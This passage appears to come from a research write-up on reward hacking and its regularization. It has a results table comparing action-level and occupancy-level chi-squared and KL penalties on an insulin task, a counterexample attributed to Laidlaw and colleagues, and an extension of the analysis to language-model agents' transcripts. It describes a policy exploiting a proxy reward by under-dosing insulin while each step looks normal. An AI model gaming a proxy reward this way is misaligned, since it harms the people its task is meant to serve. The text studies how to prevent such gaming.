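| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Reference, untrained | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

On the insulin task, whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy mattered more than which divergence it used. Both occupancy penalties cut the loss by about a third, while neither action-level penalty improved on the reference. The proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every dose looks ordinary, and still leave the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

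Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no action-level f-divergence penalty, however it is scaled, can guarantee an improvement in every environment. Their proof uses a state with high true reward but low proxy reward. At each step, the reference has a small probability of moving from this state to one with the opposite rewards, and the policy has twice that probability. Suppose the reference moves with probability 1 per cent, the policy with probability 2 per cent, and the typical horizon is 100 steps. The action-level chi-squared in the first state is then 0.01, but the policy spends a third less time there, and its proxy gain is about 100 times the penalty at β = 1.

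This counterexample works because the theorem's penalty is an average per step, so it shrinks as the horizon grows while the total effect of the drift does not. A sum over steps would be about 100 times larger here and would cancel the gain. The lemma that equates token-level KL with occupancy KL for text also has to drop the averaging factor. For agents with long runs, this is a reason to sum the token penalties without dividing by the length of the run.

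For a language-model agent, the reverse KL between whole transcripts is exactly the sum of token-level KLs over the model's own tokens, averaged over the policy's own runs, even if the environment is random. The probability of a transcript is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's replies. Given the same history, the replies have the same probability under both models, so they cancel in the ratio. The guarantee also carries over, with the chi-squared between transcripts replacing the one between responses.

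The divergence between transcripts can be much larger than the divergence between outcomes. For example, a policy can word its messages differently but run the same commands and produce the same files. Merging all transcripts that lead to the same state never increases an f-divergence, so a penalty on states lets the agent change anything that doesn't affect the state. A state penalty supports a guarantee as long as both rewards depend only on the state.

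Such a penalty is harder to compute because the probability that an agent ends in a given state can't be written down directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's visits from the reference policy's. In the insulin task, its output closely matched the exact log-ratio. The method needs fresh runs from both policies at every training iteration. Even in these small environments, the researchers had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward and trim outliers from the chi-squared estimate to keep training stable.
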